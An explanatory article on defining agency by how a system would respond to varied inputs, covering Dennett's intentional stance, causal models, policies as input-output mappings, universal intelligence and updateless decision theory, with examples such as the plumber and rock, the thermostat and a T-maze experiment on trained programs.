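# Defining agency by how a system responds to varied inputs

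## What the proposal says

In philosophy and artificial intelligence (AI) research, an agent is something that can act, such as a person but not a stone. Philosophers disagree about what makes something an agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Agency* describes a standard theory, on which a being acts intentionally when its mental states cause what it does. A rival approach is to set mental states aside and consider how the thing would respond if its circumstances were different. This approach owes much to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who proposed predicting a system's behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. AI researchers have since developed the approach into formal definitions and experiments.

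Suppose water is running through a pipe where it should not. A rock that happens to be the right size rolls in and stops the water. In an identical pipe next door, a plumber stops the water with a plug. A record of what happened would be much the same for both pipes, but the cases differ in what would have happened under other conditions. The plumber would have used a larger plug if the pipe had been wider, and would have left the pipe alone if the owner had wanted the water to run. The rock would not have adjusted to either change.

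The rock example comes from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), where it illustrates how a thing can suit an outcome perfectly by accident. *Discovering Agents* contrasts the rock with a firm that sets its price to maximise profit. If customers became more sensitive to price and the firm learned of it, it would probably choose a different price.

The proposal is that a system is an agent because of how it would respond across a range of inputs and circumstances, including many that it may never meet. A difference in behaviour is not enough, since almost everything in nature responds somehow to a change in its surroundings. Even the rock would behave differently in a wider pipe, because the water would carry it away. The plumber's behaviour, however, changes in ways that keep stopping the water. Much of the difficulty in making the proposal exact is in specifying which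 changes count without assuming from the start that the plumber has a goal.

### Why anyone wants such a definition

One advantage of the definition is that it can be applied without examining a system's internals. Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, point out that the designers of a deep reinforcement learning system (a neural network that learns by trial and error to collect reward) know its architecture and training data but still generally cannot predict what it will do. A method that uses only inputs and outputs works on any such system. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, divide the ways of probing for goals into behavioural and mechanistic ones, and the proposal is behavioural. It also leaves open whether a system is conscious. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) describes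 the definition in *Discovering Agents* as functional rather than phenomenal, which means that it concerns what a system does rather than whether it experiences anything.

The definition also requires no prior list of agents. Economics textbooks and game theory start with named players and what each of them wants, but real systems do not come with these labels. Kenton and colleagues mention reinforcement learning systems that engineers assemble from several parts, none of them an agent by itself, and train in phases with different goals. An observer could apply a test based on responses to each part and then to the whole to see which of them passes. This matters mainly for safety, because a system that competently pursues a goal may do so harmfully in situations its designers did not anticipate, so it would help developers to recognise when they have built one.

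### Three readings

"If circumstances were different" can refer to several kinds of change, and a system may respond well to one kind and not at all to another.

An experimenter can vary what the system senses. Déletang and colleagues did this with two trained programs in a simulated T-shaped maze, where a reward pill lay at the left or the right end. In the ordinary mazes, the type of floor, grass or sand, always matched the position of the pill. Both programs found the pill about 99 per cent of the time, and an observer could not have told them apart. The experimenters then moved the pill without regard to the floor. One program still went to the pill with a probability of 0.996. The other program's success fell to roughly chance (0.536 with the pill on the left, 0.473 with it on the right), because it had learned to go by the floor. Varying what a system senses therefore reveals which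 features of the world its behaviour depends on. Such dependence is a weak mark of agency, because an automatic door also responds reliably to what it senses, and few people would call it an agent for that reason.

A more demanding test is to change what the system's actions lead to and let the system know. In a series of posts on the causal foundations of safe AI, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues give the example of Mr Jones, who turns on his sprinkler because it makes his grass green. If he knew that his lawn had been replaced with grass that needed less water, he would presumably water it less. If he didn't know, he would go on watering as before, but this would not be evidence that he was indifferent to the grass. *Discovering Agents* uses this idea to define agents as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently.

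An observer can also vary the obstacles between a system and its supposed goal. If the plumber has no plug, she stuffs the pipe with a rag; if the pipe is out of reach, she shuts off the supply in the street. She uses different means to get the same result. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett gives an example of the predictions this pattern allows, about an animal looking for food: "It will go after that rabbit somehow". An obstacle usually also changes what the system senses and what its actions lead to, so this reading overlaps with the other two. Unlike them, it requires the observer to guess a goal before starting, because what counts as an obstacle depends on the goal.

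### The basic terms

A vending machine illustrates most of the vocabulary. The *system* is whatever one is judging, and the observer chooses the boundary that separates it from its surroundings. Here it is the machine, without its customers or the company that fills it. An *input* is what crosses the boundary into the system, such as a coin, and an *output* is what crosses out of it, such as a can. People who treat the system as an agent usually call inputs observations and outputs actions.

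Bennett discusses a Coke machine that another philosopher, Ned Block, described. In one state, it gives a Coke for a dime. If it gets a nickel instead, it gives nothing and moves into a second state, in which another nickel is enough for a Coke. The machine's output therefore depends on its *history*, the sequence of inputs and outputs up to a given moment, and not only on the latest input.

A *trajectory* is the one sequence of inputs and outputs that actually occurred, such as everything that went into and came out of the machine last Tuesday. A *policy* maps every possible history to an output, or to a probability distribution over outputs if chance plays a part. Ten coins, each a nickel or a dime, can arrive in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different sequences, and the policy covers all of them, including the one that occurred on Tuesday. The rock and the plumber have nearly the same trajectory but very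 different policies.

If a policy covers every possible history, it already covers those in which somebody tells the plumber that the pipes are wider now, so strictly speaking her policy does not change when she hears the news. Kenton and colleagues use "policy" more narrowly, for the rules a system follows within a single round, after it has learned whatever it could from earlier rounds. In this sense a policy can change, and *adaptation* is a change of policy in response to a change in what the system's actions lead to.

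### Interventions and counterfactuals

An *intervention* sets a variable from outside to see what changes. In *Causality I*, Mooij (2018) explains the idea with a row of nine dominoes, each of which directly topples only the next. Holding the fifth domino upright is an intervention on it. That domino no longer depends on the fourth, but every other link in the row is unchanged, so the last four dominoes remain standing.

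To work out the effects of interventions in less obvious cases, researchers use a *structural causal model*: a set of variables with an equation for each, stating how it depends on its direct causes. Hammond, Everitt and colleagues, in *Causality: A Brief Introduction*, give a small one about a garden. It rains on 30 per cent of days. The sprinkler is on exactly when it is not raining, and the grass becomes green exactly when it rains or the sprinkler is on. Writing R for rain, S for the sprinkler and G for green grass, the equations are:

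S = not R

G = R or S

One can now ask three questions about the sprinkler being off, and they have three different answers.

- An observer who merely picks out the days on which the sprinkler is off will find green grass on all of them, because those are the rainy days.
- Someone who goes out on a new day and switches the sprinkler off has replaced the first equation with "S = off". The grass then depends on the rain alone, and the chance that it becomes green is 30 per cent.
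- Suppose instead that the sprinkler was on today and the grass became green. Would it have become green today with the sprinkler off? The sprinkler is never on in the rain, so today was dry, and the answer is certainly no.

The last of these is a strict counterfactual, which concerns the same occasion with one thing changed and all the background conditions as they really were. An intervention, by contrast, means running a new trial with the input changed. The difference matters whenever chance is involved. For example, two devices might each take a light as input and answer yes or no by tossing an internal coin. One ignores the light, while the other reverses the coin's answer whenever the light is on. Each says yes half the time whether the light is on or off, so the two have the same policy and no number of new trials will distinguish them. But on any particular occasion, only the reversing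 device would have given the opposite answer if the light had been different.

Déletang and colleagues describe how to test strict counterfactuals on software that runs in a simulator: rewind an episode, change one thing and run it again with the same random numbers. Without that access, an analyst has to rely on assumptions about what sort of system it is. In one of their experiments, one of two gates opened and an unknown program picked up a red pill rather than a green one. They asked which pill it would have picked up if the other gate had opened, and their model gave red a probability of 0.992. This answer depended on their assumption that every program in the reference population prefers either red or green, and they had trained one program of each kind to build the model. They accept that nobody can check such an answer by experiment, and that it would be meaningless without a suitable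 reference population.

People and animals cannot be rewound, so nearly all the tests of agency use interventions, even where the researchers talk about counterfactuals. Kenton and colleagues, for example, write about a system that "counterfactually adapts", but their proposed procedure uses only the results of interventions as data. The term *counterfactual input* is also used loosely, to mean any input that the system did not receive, when one asks what it would have done in response.

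### The thermostat

Discussions of agency often use the household thermostat as an example because it does a little of what agents do. Bennett describes one meant to keep a room close to 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Its switch closes when the temperature falls to 66 degrees, turning the heater on, and opens when the temperature rises to 70, turning the heater off. Between those temperatures, the switch stays as it is. At 68 degrees the heater may therefore be on or off, depending on whether the room was last at 66 or at 70, so even this device's output depends on past temperatures as well as the current one.

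The thermostat responds correctly to changes in what it senses but not to changes in the consequences of its actions. Kenton and colleagues imagine altering the heater so that it cools the room. When the room reaches 66 degrees, the switch closes and stays closed, so the room keeps getting colder. Because the thermostat does not adapt, it is not an agent by their definition. They add that its designers would probably have built it differently had they known about the altered heater, and that the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent.

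The thermostat can overcome some obstacles but not others. If somebody opens a window, the heater runs longer and, if it is powerful enough, the room still returns to 70 degrees. If somebody unplugs the heater, the switch closes and nothing else happens, because the thermostat has no other way to warm the room.

Bennett thinks a thermostat doesn't want or believe anything, because a single simple mechanism accounts for all of its behaviour. A definition that considers only responses cannot use this reason, since it depends on how the device works inside. MacDermott and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree along several dimensions, and place the thermostat below a fish and the fish below a human being.

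## The agent as a mapping from inputs to outputs

We can picture a policy as a table that lists an output for every possible history. AI researchers use several mathematical versions of this table, which differ in how they treat chance and what they include in a history. All the versions leave out how the system arrives at its outputs.

### Agent function and agent program

In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig call something an agent if it can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. Its *agent function* is an external description that maps every possible sequence of inputs to an action. Its *agent program* runs inside the agent, on a physical device, and produces the action.

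The main example is a robot vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, A and B. The robot senses which square it is in and whether that square is dirty. It can move left, move right, suck up dirt or do nothing. One possible agent function is to suck if the current square is dirty and otherwise move to the other square. There are four possible inputs at each step, so a table listing the action for every input sequence has 4 rows for the first step, 16 for the second and 64 for the third. A three-line program produces all the rows, because the action depends only on the latest input.

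A program could also store the whole table and look up each action. Russell and Norvig estimate that such a lookup table for chess would need at least 10¹⁵⁰ entries, while the observable universe contains fewer than 10⁸⁰ atoms. Nobody could build a program with that table, but in principle it would have the same agent function as a much smaller program that worked out its moves.

An experimenter who did not know the program could fill in the table by trying every sequence of inputs and recording what the system did. If the system sometimes acted at random, the experimenter would have to try each sequence many times to estimate the probabilities. Every trial would also have to start from the same initial state.

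### What one run leaves open

A small example shows how little of the table an observer usually sees. Imagine a box with a button and a lamp. At each of three steps, somebody either presses the button or leaves it alone, and the lamp then lights or stays dark. There are two possible input histories at the first step, four at the second and eight at the third, so the table has 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 rows. The lamp can be on or off in each row, which gives 2¹⁴ = 16,384 deterministic policies, meaning policies that leave nothing to chance. (The rows need to list only the inputs, because the past outputs of a deterministic box follow from them.)

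Suppose an observer presses the button at the first step only, and the lamp lights at the first step only. This run fills in 3 of the 14 rows. The other 11 could contain anything, so 2¹¹ = 2,048 policies still fit what the observer saw. Here are three of them, with what the lamp would have done if the observer had pressed the button at other times:

| Policy | Press at step 1 only (observed) | Press at steps 1 and 2 | Press at step 2 only |
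|---|---|---|---|
| Light whenever somebody presses | on, off, off | on, on, off | off, on, off |
| Light at step 1, whatever happens | on, off, off | on, off, off | on, off, off |
| Light at the first press only | on, off, off | on, off, off | off, on, off |

Only eight of the 16,384 policies ignore the button completely, one for each output sequence of on and off. But whatever happens in a single run, one of those eight would have produced it. A single run of a deterministic system therefore can't rule out that its inputs make no difference. An observer who watches the rock stop the water once can't rule this out for the rock either.

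A second run with different inputs can settle that question, because if the lamp behaves differently, none of the eight fits any longer. But the observer needs eight runs to fill in the whole table, since each row for the third step comes up in only one of the eight possible input sequences. Even for a box with one button and one lamp, a table covering ten steps has 2,046 rows and takes 1,024 runs to fill in.

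### Policies that involve chance

Marcus Hutter's theory of ideal learning agents uses a more general mapping, which gives a probability for every action after every possible history. In *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward (a number indicating how good the agent's situation is), and the agent replies with an action.

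The history in this version includes the agent's own past actions, which matter once chance is involved. Suppose a player tosses a coin to decide whether to go left or right and then repeats that choice forever. The first choice is equally likely to be left or right, and only someone who knows it can predict the second with certainty.

In an example from Legg and Hutter, a player guesses how many of two tossed 50-cent coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, so the best policy is always to guess one. A more sophisticated player might count the heads and change its guess if the coins seemed biased. If each coin landed heads 80 per cent of the time, two heads would come up in 64 per cent of rounds, and guessing two would be better. The full policy already includes this change of behaviour, as it does for the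 plumber who hears that the pipes are wider.

### Transducers

*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) describes the same kind of mapping one step at a time, using an object called a *transducer*. A transducer consists of a probability distribution over the next output and a rule that specifies, for each input and each output with nonzero probability, which transducer the system becomes next. For example, once Block's Coke machine has taken a nickel and given nothing, it is a different transducer from before, because one more nickel will now produce a Coke.

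This definition describes transducers in terms of other transducers, with no base case to start from. A mathematical method called coinduction makes such definitions rigorous, though they may look circular. One can picture a transducer as a tree that branches forever, in which every branch is a complete tree of the same kind. The simplest transducers stay the same after every step, whatever happens, like a coin that is tossed afresh each time.

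The next transducer depends on the output as well as the input because an output can be informative about what will follow. Suppose a sealed box contains one of two devices, with equal probability. One device answers yes 90 per cent of the time, and the other answers yes 10 per cent of the time. To someone outside, the chance that the first answer is yes is one half. If the answer is yes, the chance that the box contains the device that usually says yes rises to 90 per cent, and the chance of a second yes is

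0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

The box is now a different transducer, although nothing inside it has changed. McGregor and colleagues show that every move from one transducer to the next is an update by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence.

Transducers also satisfy the causality condition, which is that no output depends on later inputs. More precisely, the probability of the outputs so far, given the inputs so far, must be the same whichever input comes next. Without this condition, each of the lamp's eight complete input sequences could be paired with any of the eight complete output sequences, which gives 8⁸ = 16,777,216 mappings. In most of these, whether the lamp lights at the first step depends on whether someone presses the button at the third. Only 16,384 of the mappings, or one in 1,024, satisfy the condition.

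The condition allows foresight. If the plumber fits a plug on Monday because she has heard that the pipe will flood on Tuesday, her action depends on the forecast, which she heard before she acted.

The order of inputs and outputs is only a convention, and McGregor and colleagues use a slightly different one from the lamp example. Their transducers give a first output before receiving any input, so a table for three steps would have 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 rows instead of 14.

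A larger assumption is that someone could know the whole mapping. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, a companion paper for cognitive scientists, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) imagine a theorist studying something like a robot that somebody else designed for an unknown purpose. They assume the theorist knows, or at least has a model of, how the robot would behave under any sequence of inputs over any number of trials. For a real robot, the theorist could test only a tiny sample of those sequences and would have to infer how it would respond to the rest.

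### Scoring a whole policy

Russell and Norvig call an agent rational if, for every possible sequence of inputs, it selects the action expected to score best on some performance measure, given its evidence and any built-in knowledge. Their vacuum cleaner is rational if it earns a point for each clean square at each step, provided clean squares stay clean and it knows the layout of its world. If each move loses it a point, the same policy does badly, because the robot keeps moving back and forth after both squares are clean. Whether a policy is good therefore depends on a measure that someone has to supply.

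Legg and Hutter avoid choosing one measure by scoring a policy across an enormous range of environments, each with its own rewards. They start from an informal definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn it into a formula for what they call universal intelligence:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

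The terms have the following meanings.

- π is the policy, and Υ(π) is its score.
- μ is an environment, which is itself a mapping. It gives the probability of each observation and reward after every possible history.
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. This limit keeps the sums finite and spares Legg and Hutter from having to decide how much less a distant reward should count than an immediate one.
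- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the policy can expect to collect in μ. The goal is whatever that environment happens to reward.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, which is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the total. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

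The environments must be weighted because there are infinitely many of them, and they cannot all count equally in a finite total. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because they regard preferring simple explanations of what one has observed as a mark of intelligence.

The chess computer Deep Blue would score very low because it can only play chess, which has a small weight. A crude learner that remembers which action has worked best after each observation would score higher, since it can learn simple regularities in a great many environments.

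Looking ahead raises the score further. One of Legg and Hutter's test environments is a playground slide. The agent can rest at the bottom for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down for a larger one. Rewards halve with each step, and sliding gives 16 times the reward of resting at the same step. Over two steps, climbing and sliding gives more than five times the total reward of resting twice. An agent that considers only its next reward will stay at the bottom, apart from any random moves, while one that plans two steps ahead will climb. AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, gets the highest possible score. It weighs every environment that could have produced its history so far and chooses the action with the greatest expected future reward.

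A policy's score depends on the whole table, including what the policy would do in environments it will never meet, so changing a single entry can change the score. But no program can compute K in general, so nobody can calculate the score exactly. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) proposes a substitute on the grounds that the original is only a theoretical definition, unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. K also depends somewhat on the programming language used for the descriptions. Legg and Hutter expect the difference to be small for reasonable choices of language, but even a difference of ten bits would change an environment's weight by a factor of about a thousand.

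Universal intelligence is also a measure of ability, not a test of agency. It gives every policy a score, even one that acts at random. Because the goals come from outside, through the reward signal, a system that pursued its own goal and ignored the rewards would probably score badly, however resourceful it was.

### Choosing a whole policy

Decision theories usually recommend the best action given what the agent has observed. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai proposed a different approach, later called updateless decision theory. According to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, the agent should have the policy that looks best given the beliefs it held before it made any observations.

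The two approaches can disagree, as Dai shows with a problem called counterfactual mugging. An agent has $100. Omega, an imaginary being that is good at predicting behaviour, tosses a fair coin. After heads, Omega asks the agent for the $100. After tails, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. An agent that has already seen heads can only lose by paying. But if Omega's predictions are always right, an agent whose policy is to pay ends up with nothing after heads and $10,100 after tails, for an average of $5,050. An agent whose policy is to refuse ends up with $100 either way. After tails, the agent with the paying policy receives the $10,000 because its table says to pay after heads, even though it never uses that entry.

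Dai's original version of the theory still selected one output at a time. When the agent received an input, it worked out the logical consequences of its program returning each possible output for that input. In 2010 Dai found a case that this procedure might get wrong. Omega copies an agent and tells one copy that it is number 1 and the other that it is number 2. Each copy has to choose A or B without communicating with the other. If they choose differently, each gets $10. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

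Copy 1 might reason that copy 2 runs the same program and will therefore make the same choice. In that case copy 1 gets nothing whether it chooses A or B. Alternatively, it might suppose that choosing A implies that copy 2 chooses B and, by symmetry, that choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses A. Both options then seem to be worth $10, so copy 1 may as well choose A. But copy 2 can reason the same way and also choose A, and then neither gets any money.

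Dai's solution was to have the agent set its number aside and compare complete mappings from numbers to choices. There are only four:

| If told 1 | If told 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

Two mappings tie for best. Both copies run the same program, so they break the tie in the same way, for instance by taking the first one listed. Each copy then looks up its own number, so copy 1 chooses A and copy 2 chooses B. The copies have the same policy but behave differently, which is the reverse of the case of the rock and the plumber.

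McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states the revised procedure as a formula. For each mapping f from inputs to outputs, the agent calculates

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E), summed over every possible course of events E

Here U(E) is how much the agent values the course of events E, and M(f, E) is the probability that E would happen if the agent's program implemented f. The agent finds the mapping with the highest total and gives the output that mapping assigns to the input it has received. The calculation does not depend on the input, so the agent needs to do it only once.

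The same change helps when the other copy is hypothetical. In an example from LessWrong, an agent sees how a coin has landed and chooses between $10 and $20, but gets nothing if it would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. An agent that compares whole mappings always takes the $20, while one that decides one input at a time may take the $10 if it expects that it would have taken $10 in the other case.

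All of this relies on M, and Dai left open how an agent could work out what logically follows from its own program's behaviour. A programmer could make the original version work in the two-copies case by building in the expectation that copy 1 chooses A and copy 2 chooses B, but the programmer would then have chosen the mapping for the agent. The solution also depends on the copies having the same program and preferences. Two agents with different programs might break the tie in different ways and both choose A.

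### What a mapping leaves undecided

Dai's theory is about which policy an agent should have, and it assumes that there is an agent. The mathematics of policies cannot establish that something is an agent, because anything with inputs and outputs has a mapping from one to the other. Legg and Hutter place no restriction on what π may be, and their examples include an algorithm that prints the digits of a number. The rock has a mapping too, if we treat the width of the pipe as its input and whether it stays put as its output. Russell and Norvig accept that one could regard a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" after receiving "2 + 2 =", but they think this would hardly help anyone understand calculators. They treat the idea of an agent as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and everything else.

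The environment also maps inputs to outputs. In the coin game, the player maps past results to guesses, while the apparatus, which tosses the coins and pays out, maps guesses to results and rewards. McGregor and colleagues represent both sides as transducers, with each one's outputs serving as the other's inputs. The form of the mapping alone is therefore not enough to tell which side is the player.

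Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) face the same difficulty in *Agents and Devices*, where a triangle moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. They consider simple "devices" whose next move depends only on their last move and what is in the square ahead. With 4 possible last moves and 6 kinds of square, there are 24 situations, and in each the device can move in any of 4 directions. This allows 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, deterministic devices, one of which follows the walls. They also consider agents that head for one of the balloons. Mathematically, the devices and the agents are both functions from histories to probabilities of moves.

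McGregor and colleagues prove that every policy fits at least a trivial goal, so a definition of agency has to require more of the mapping than that some goal fits it. Orseau and colleagues compare two ways an observer can describe a system, a distinction they take from Dennett. The observer can describe it as a device, by listing what it does in each situation, or as an agent, by naming its goal and working out its actions from that. They treat the system as more likely to be an agent when the goal-based description better accounts for its behaviour.

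## The intentional stance

The choice Orseau and colleagues offer between describing a thing as a device and describing it by its goal goes back to Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971). Dennett was writing about belief and desire, and he used the term *intentional system* for anything whose behaviour people can predict by assuming that it has beliefs and desires. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay written for AI safety researchers, extends the account to agency and defines an agent as a system that people can reliably predict in this way.

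### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Someone playing chess against a computer would like to know its next move. Dennett distinguishes three ways of working it out.

From the *physical stance*, the player predicts the machine's reply from its physical state and the laws of nature, tracing the effects of each keystroke through the circuits. This would work in principle, but there are too many variables for anyone to track. People take the physical stance towards computers mostly when something has gone wrong. For example, it takes very little physics to predict that an unplugged computer will not respond.

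A player who takes the *design stance* assumes that the machine will do what its designers built it to do. If the player knows the program, they can follow its instructions by hand to find the machine's move. Most people predict alarm clocks this way, without knowing whether a spring or a battery powers them. These predictions fail if the clock breaks, and predicting what it would do if filled with liquid helium requires physics.

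From the *intentional stance*, the player assumes that the design is good as well as intact. The player works out the most rational move, given the rules, the aim of checkmate and the computer's information, and expects the computer to make it. This is riskier than the design stance, because it fails whenever the program has a weakness. But even in 1971 the best chess programs were too complex for their own designers to predict from the design stance, so an opponent had no better method. The calculation is the same whether the player calls the computer's information "beliefs" or something more cautious.

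### The strategy step by step

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes the procedure in more detail. It has four steps.

1. Decide to treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. As a rule, these are the truths that matter to its interests and that its experience has made available to it.
3. Work out what desires it ought to have. For people, the list begins with survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and it grows to include whatever they believe will help them get these things.
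4. Predict that it will act to further its desires in the light of its beliefs.

An example from 1971 shows how little information it takes to predict behavior using the intentional stance. A mouse can see a cat waiting at one mousehole and cheese at another. Almost anybody can predict which way the mouse will go without having studied its brain or training.

The second and third steps depend on each other. People do not usually know the ratio of spectacle-wearers to trouser-wearers in a room, although they could easily count, because the ratio does not interest them. So an observer needs some idea of a person's desires to work out the person's beliefs, and also needs some idea of the beliefs to work out the desires. A man's standing under a tree is evidence that he believes it is raining only if he wants to stay dry, and it is evidence that he wants to stay dry only if he believes the tree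 will shelter him. Dennett avoids this circularity by starting with the beliefs and desires the person ought to have. Evolution has produced creatures that mostly want what they need and mostly believe what is true, so an observer can begin with those beliefs and desires and correct the mistakes later.

Predictions made from the intentional stance are often rough. In a typical chess position, perhaps six of the many legal moves have any merit, and the stance may not let us predict which of those six a player will choose. Nobody can use it to predict exactly which shares a trader will buy. Other predictions are very safe. Dennett was willing to bet that if he asked a thousand American mathematicians what seven times five is, more than nine hundred would say thirty-five.

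The strategy also works, to some degree, on things few people would call rational. A clam that has detected danger keeps its shell shut until it is "convinced" the danger has passed. Gardeners in places with late spring storms should plant apple varieties that are "cautious" about concluding that spring has come. An electrician explained to Dennett how to protect a water pump from lightning by saying that lightning always wants the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking the second-best. Dennett does not try to divide this list into real believers and things we merely treat as believers, but he does have to show that some things do not belong on it.

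### The lectern and the thermostat

Dennett uses the lectern in his lecture room as an example. It could be described as believing that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wanting above all to remain there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does. If that is enough to make the lectern an intentional system, then everything is an intentional system.

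Dennett excludes the lectern because the intentional strategy adds no predictive power. Everyone already knew that the lectern would do nothing, and he chose its beliefs and desires to fit that. Its response to being moved would also exclude it. If two students carried the lectern into the corridor, it would stay there, whereas an agent that wanted to be in the lecture room would try to get back. An observer could save the interpretation by saying that the lectern now believes the corridor is the centre of the world, but then the interpretation would fit whatever happened and predict nothing.

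The thermostat is a harder case, since the engineer who built it can predict its behavior without mentioning beliefs. Dennett still keeps it on the list, at the bottom. He first supposes that it has about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on, but then decides that even this is too generous. The same mechanism could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to different parts, so nothing in it is specifically about heat.

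He then imagines improving the device. It gets an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear so that the occupants can tell it how cold they are, and enough knowledge of geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. It chooses its own fuel and buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer. With each addition, the device could do fewer other jobs without being rebuilt, and there is more reason to say that its beliefs are about the temperature of this room. It also becomes harder to move the device without its detecting the change and going into a new state that suits its new surroundings, whereas the simple thermostat would carry on as before.

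Dennett finds "no magic moment" between the thermostat and a human being, only differences of degree, though he thinks these are enormous. On his account, then, an improved thermostat has richer beliefs partly because of how it would respond if someone moved it somewhere else.

### What the Martian misses

The philosopher Robert Nozick asked Dennett to imagine Martians of vastly superior intelligence who could predict everything humans do from physics alone. They would no more need the intentional stance to predict humans than an engineer needs it to predict a thermostat, so it might seem that, from their point of view, humans have no beliefs.

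Dennett replies that these Martians would be missing something real. He imagines them watching a stockbroker phone in an order for 500 shares of General Motors. They predict exactly how his fingers will move and his vocal cords will vibrate. But he could have moved his fingers differently or used other words, or another person could have placed the order, and the market would have responded in the same way. A Martian who does not realise this has missed a pattern that covers all the possible ways of making the purchase.

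Under these counterfactuals, other outputs of the same kind from the broker would have had the same effect. The plumber's behaviour has a different pattern, in which different inputs lead to different outputs that serve the same end. Interchangeable details are also common in things that are not agents. Countless arrangements of molecules give a gas the same pressure, and a Martian who tracked every molecule but had no concept of pressure would miss that pattern too.

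Other parts of Dennett's discussion do concern inputs. He says that what people do at certain points depends on whether they believe or want some particular thing, and not on the countless other ways they differ. A broker who had just learned that the company was about to fail would presumably not have placed the order. Dennett also describes a prediction contest between a Martian and a human. They watch Mrs Gardner take a call from her husband, who is bringing his boss home to dinner within the hour and will pick up a bottle of wine on the way. The human predicts that two people will arrive by car within an hour, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but has to calculate, among much else, that the car will slow down at a junction five miles away and avoid a collision. The human can ignore the junction because Mr Gardner would have coped with whatever traffic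 he met there.

The clearest example of a varied input is a thought experiment Dennett used in 1971 to criticise the psychologist B. F. Skinner. Skinner wanted to predict behaviour from laws connecting stimuli with bodily movements, without mentioning beliefs or desires. In the thought experiment, a mouse has learned to take exactly four steps forward and press a bar with its nose to get food. The experimenter then moves the bar an inch farther away. If the mouse had learned only a series of movements, it would take four steps and jab its nose into the air, but Dennett expects it to take a fifth step.

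A follower of Skinner might say that the mouse had learned to produce an effect, the lowering of the bar, by whatever movements it took. Dennett answers with a second imaginary experiment, in which a man is rewarded for pressing the button under the longer of two pictures. The experimenter then shows him the Müller-Lyer illusion, where arrowheads make one line look longer than it is. If he had learned to pick the longer picture, the illusion would not affect him, but Dennett expects him to pick the one that looks longer. An observer therefore has to consider what the man will believe about a new input to predict how he will respond to it.

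### Whether the pattern depends on the observer

In 1971, Dennett defined intentional systems relative to an observer and the observer's methods of predicting them. This suggests that agency depends on the observer's abilities, so a chess program could stop being an agent when a more capable engineer observed it. Ten years later, he tried to discourage this reading. He argued that anyone is free to take the intentional stance or not, but that how well it would work is an objective matter.

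Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, supports this with a test for whether a pattern is really there. He printed several small pictures, each with 900 dots in ten rows of ninety. A program made each picture by printing ten black dots, then ten white dots and so on, to form five black bars, and then adding random noise. Listing every dot always gives an exact copy of a picture and takes 900 bits. Often it is shorter to state the rule and list the exceptions. Specifying a position between 1 and 900 takes ten bits, so if nine dots are wrong, the exceptions take 90 bits, and the rule itself is short. If half the dots are wrong, listing the roughly 450 exceptions takes far more bits than sending the whole picture.

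By this test, data contain a pattern if some description of them is shorter than the complete list, even if nobody has thought of that description. Someone who reads the dots as a string of digits may see no pattern, but the bars are still there.

Dennett applies the idea to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At each tick of a clock, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three neighbours on turns on or stays on, and every other cell turns off or stays off. These rules determine everything that happens and nothing is hidden, so anyone with enough patience can predict the grid perfectly, as the Martians predict us. Yet someone could in principle build a computer out of moving groups of cells and have it play chess. An observer who recognises the computer can predict what the grid will do by looking for a good chess move, instead of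 calculating the states of a few trillion cells over a few hundred thousand ticks. An observer who knows all the physics but doesn't recognise the computer has to do that calculation, and misses a chess player that is really there.

This answers Nozick well for human beings. It also gives a better reason for excluding the lectern than the original one, which depended on what the audience already knew. "It stays where it is" is a shorter description of the lectern's behaviour than any that includes beliefs and desires, whoever is listening. The same comparison is awkward for the thermostat. A rule for when the switch opens and closes is about as short as an account of what the thermostat wants, so it is unclear what the account adds. Orseau and colleagues later used Bayes' rule to make this kind of comparison numerical.

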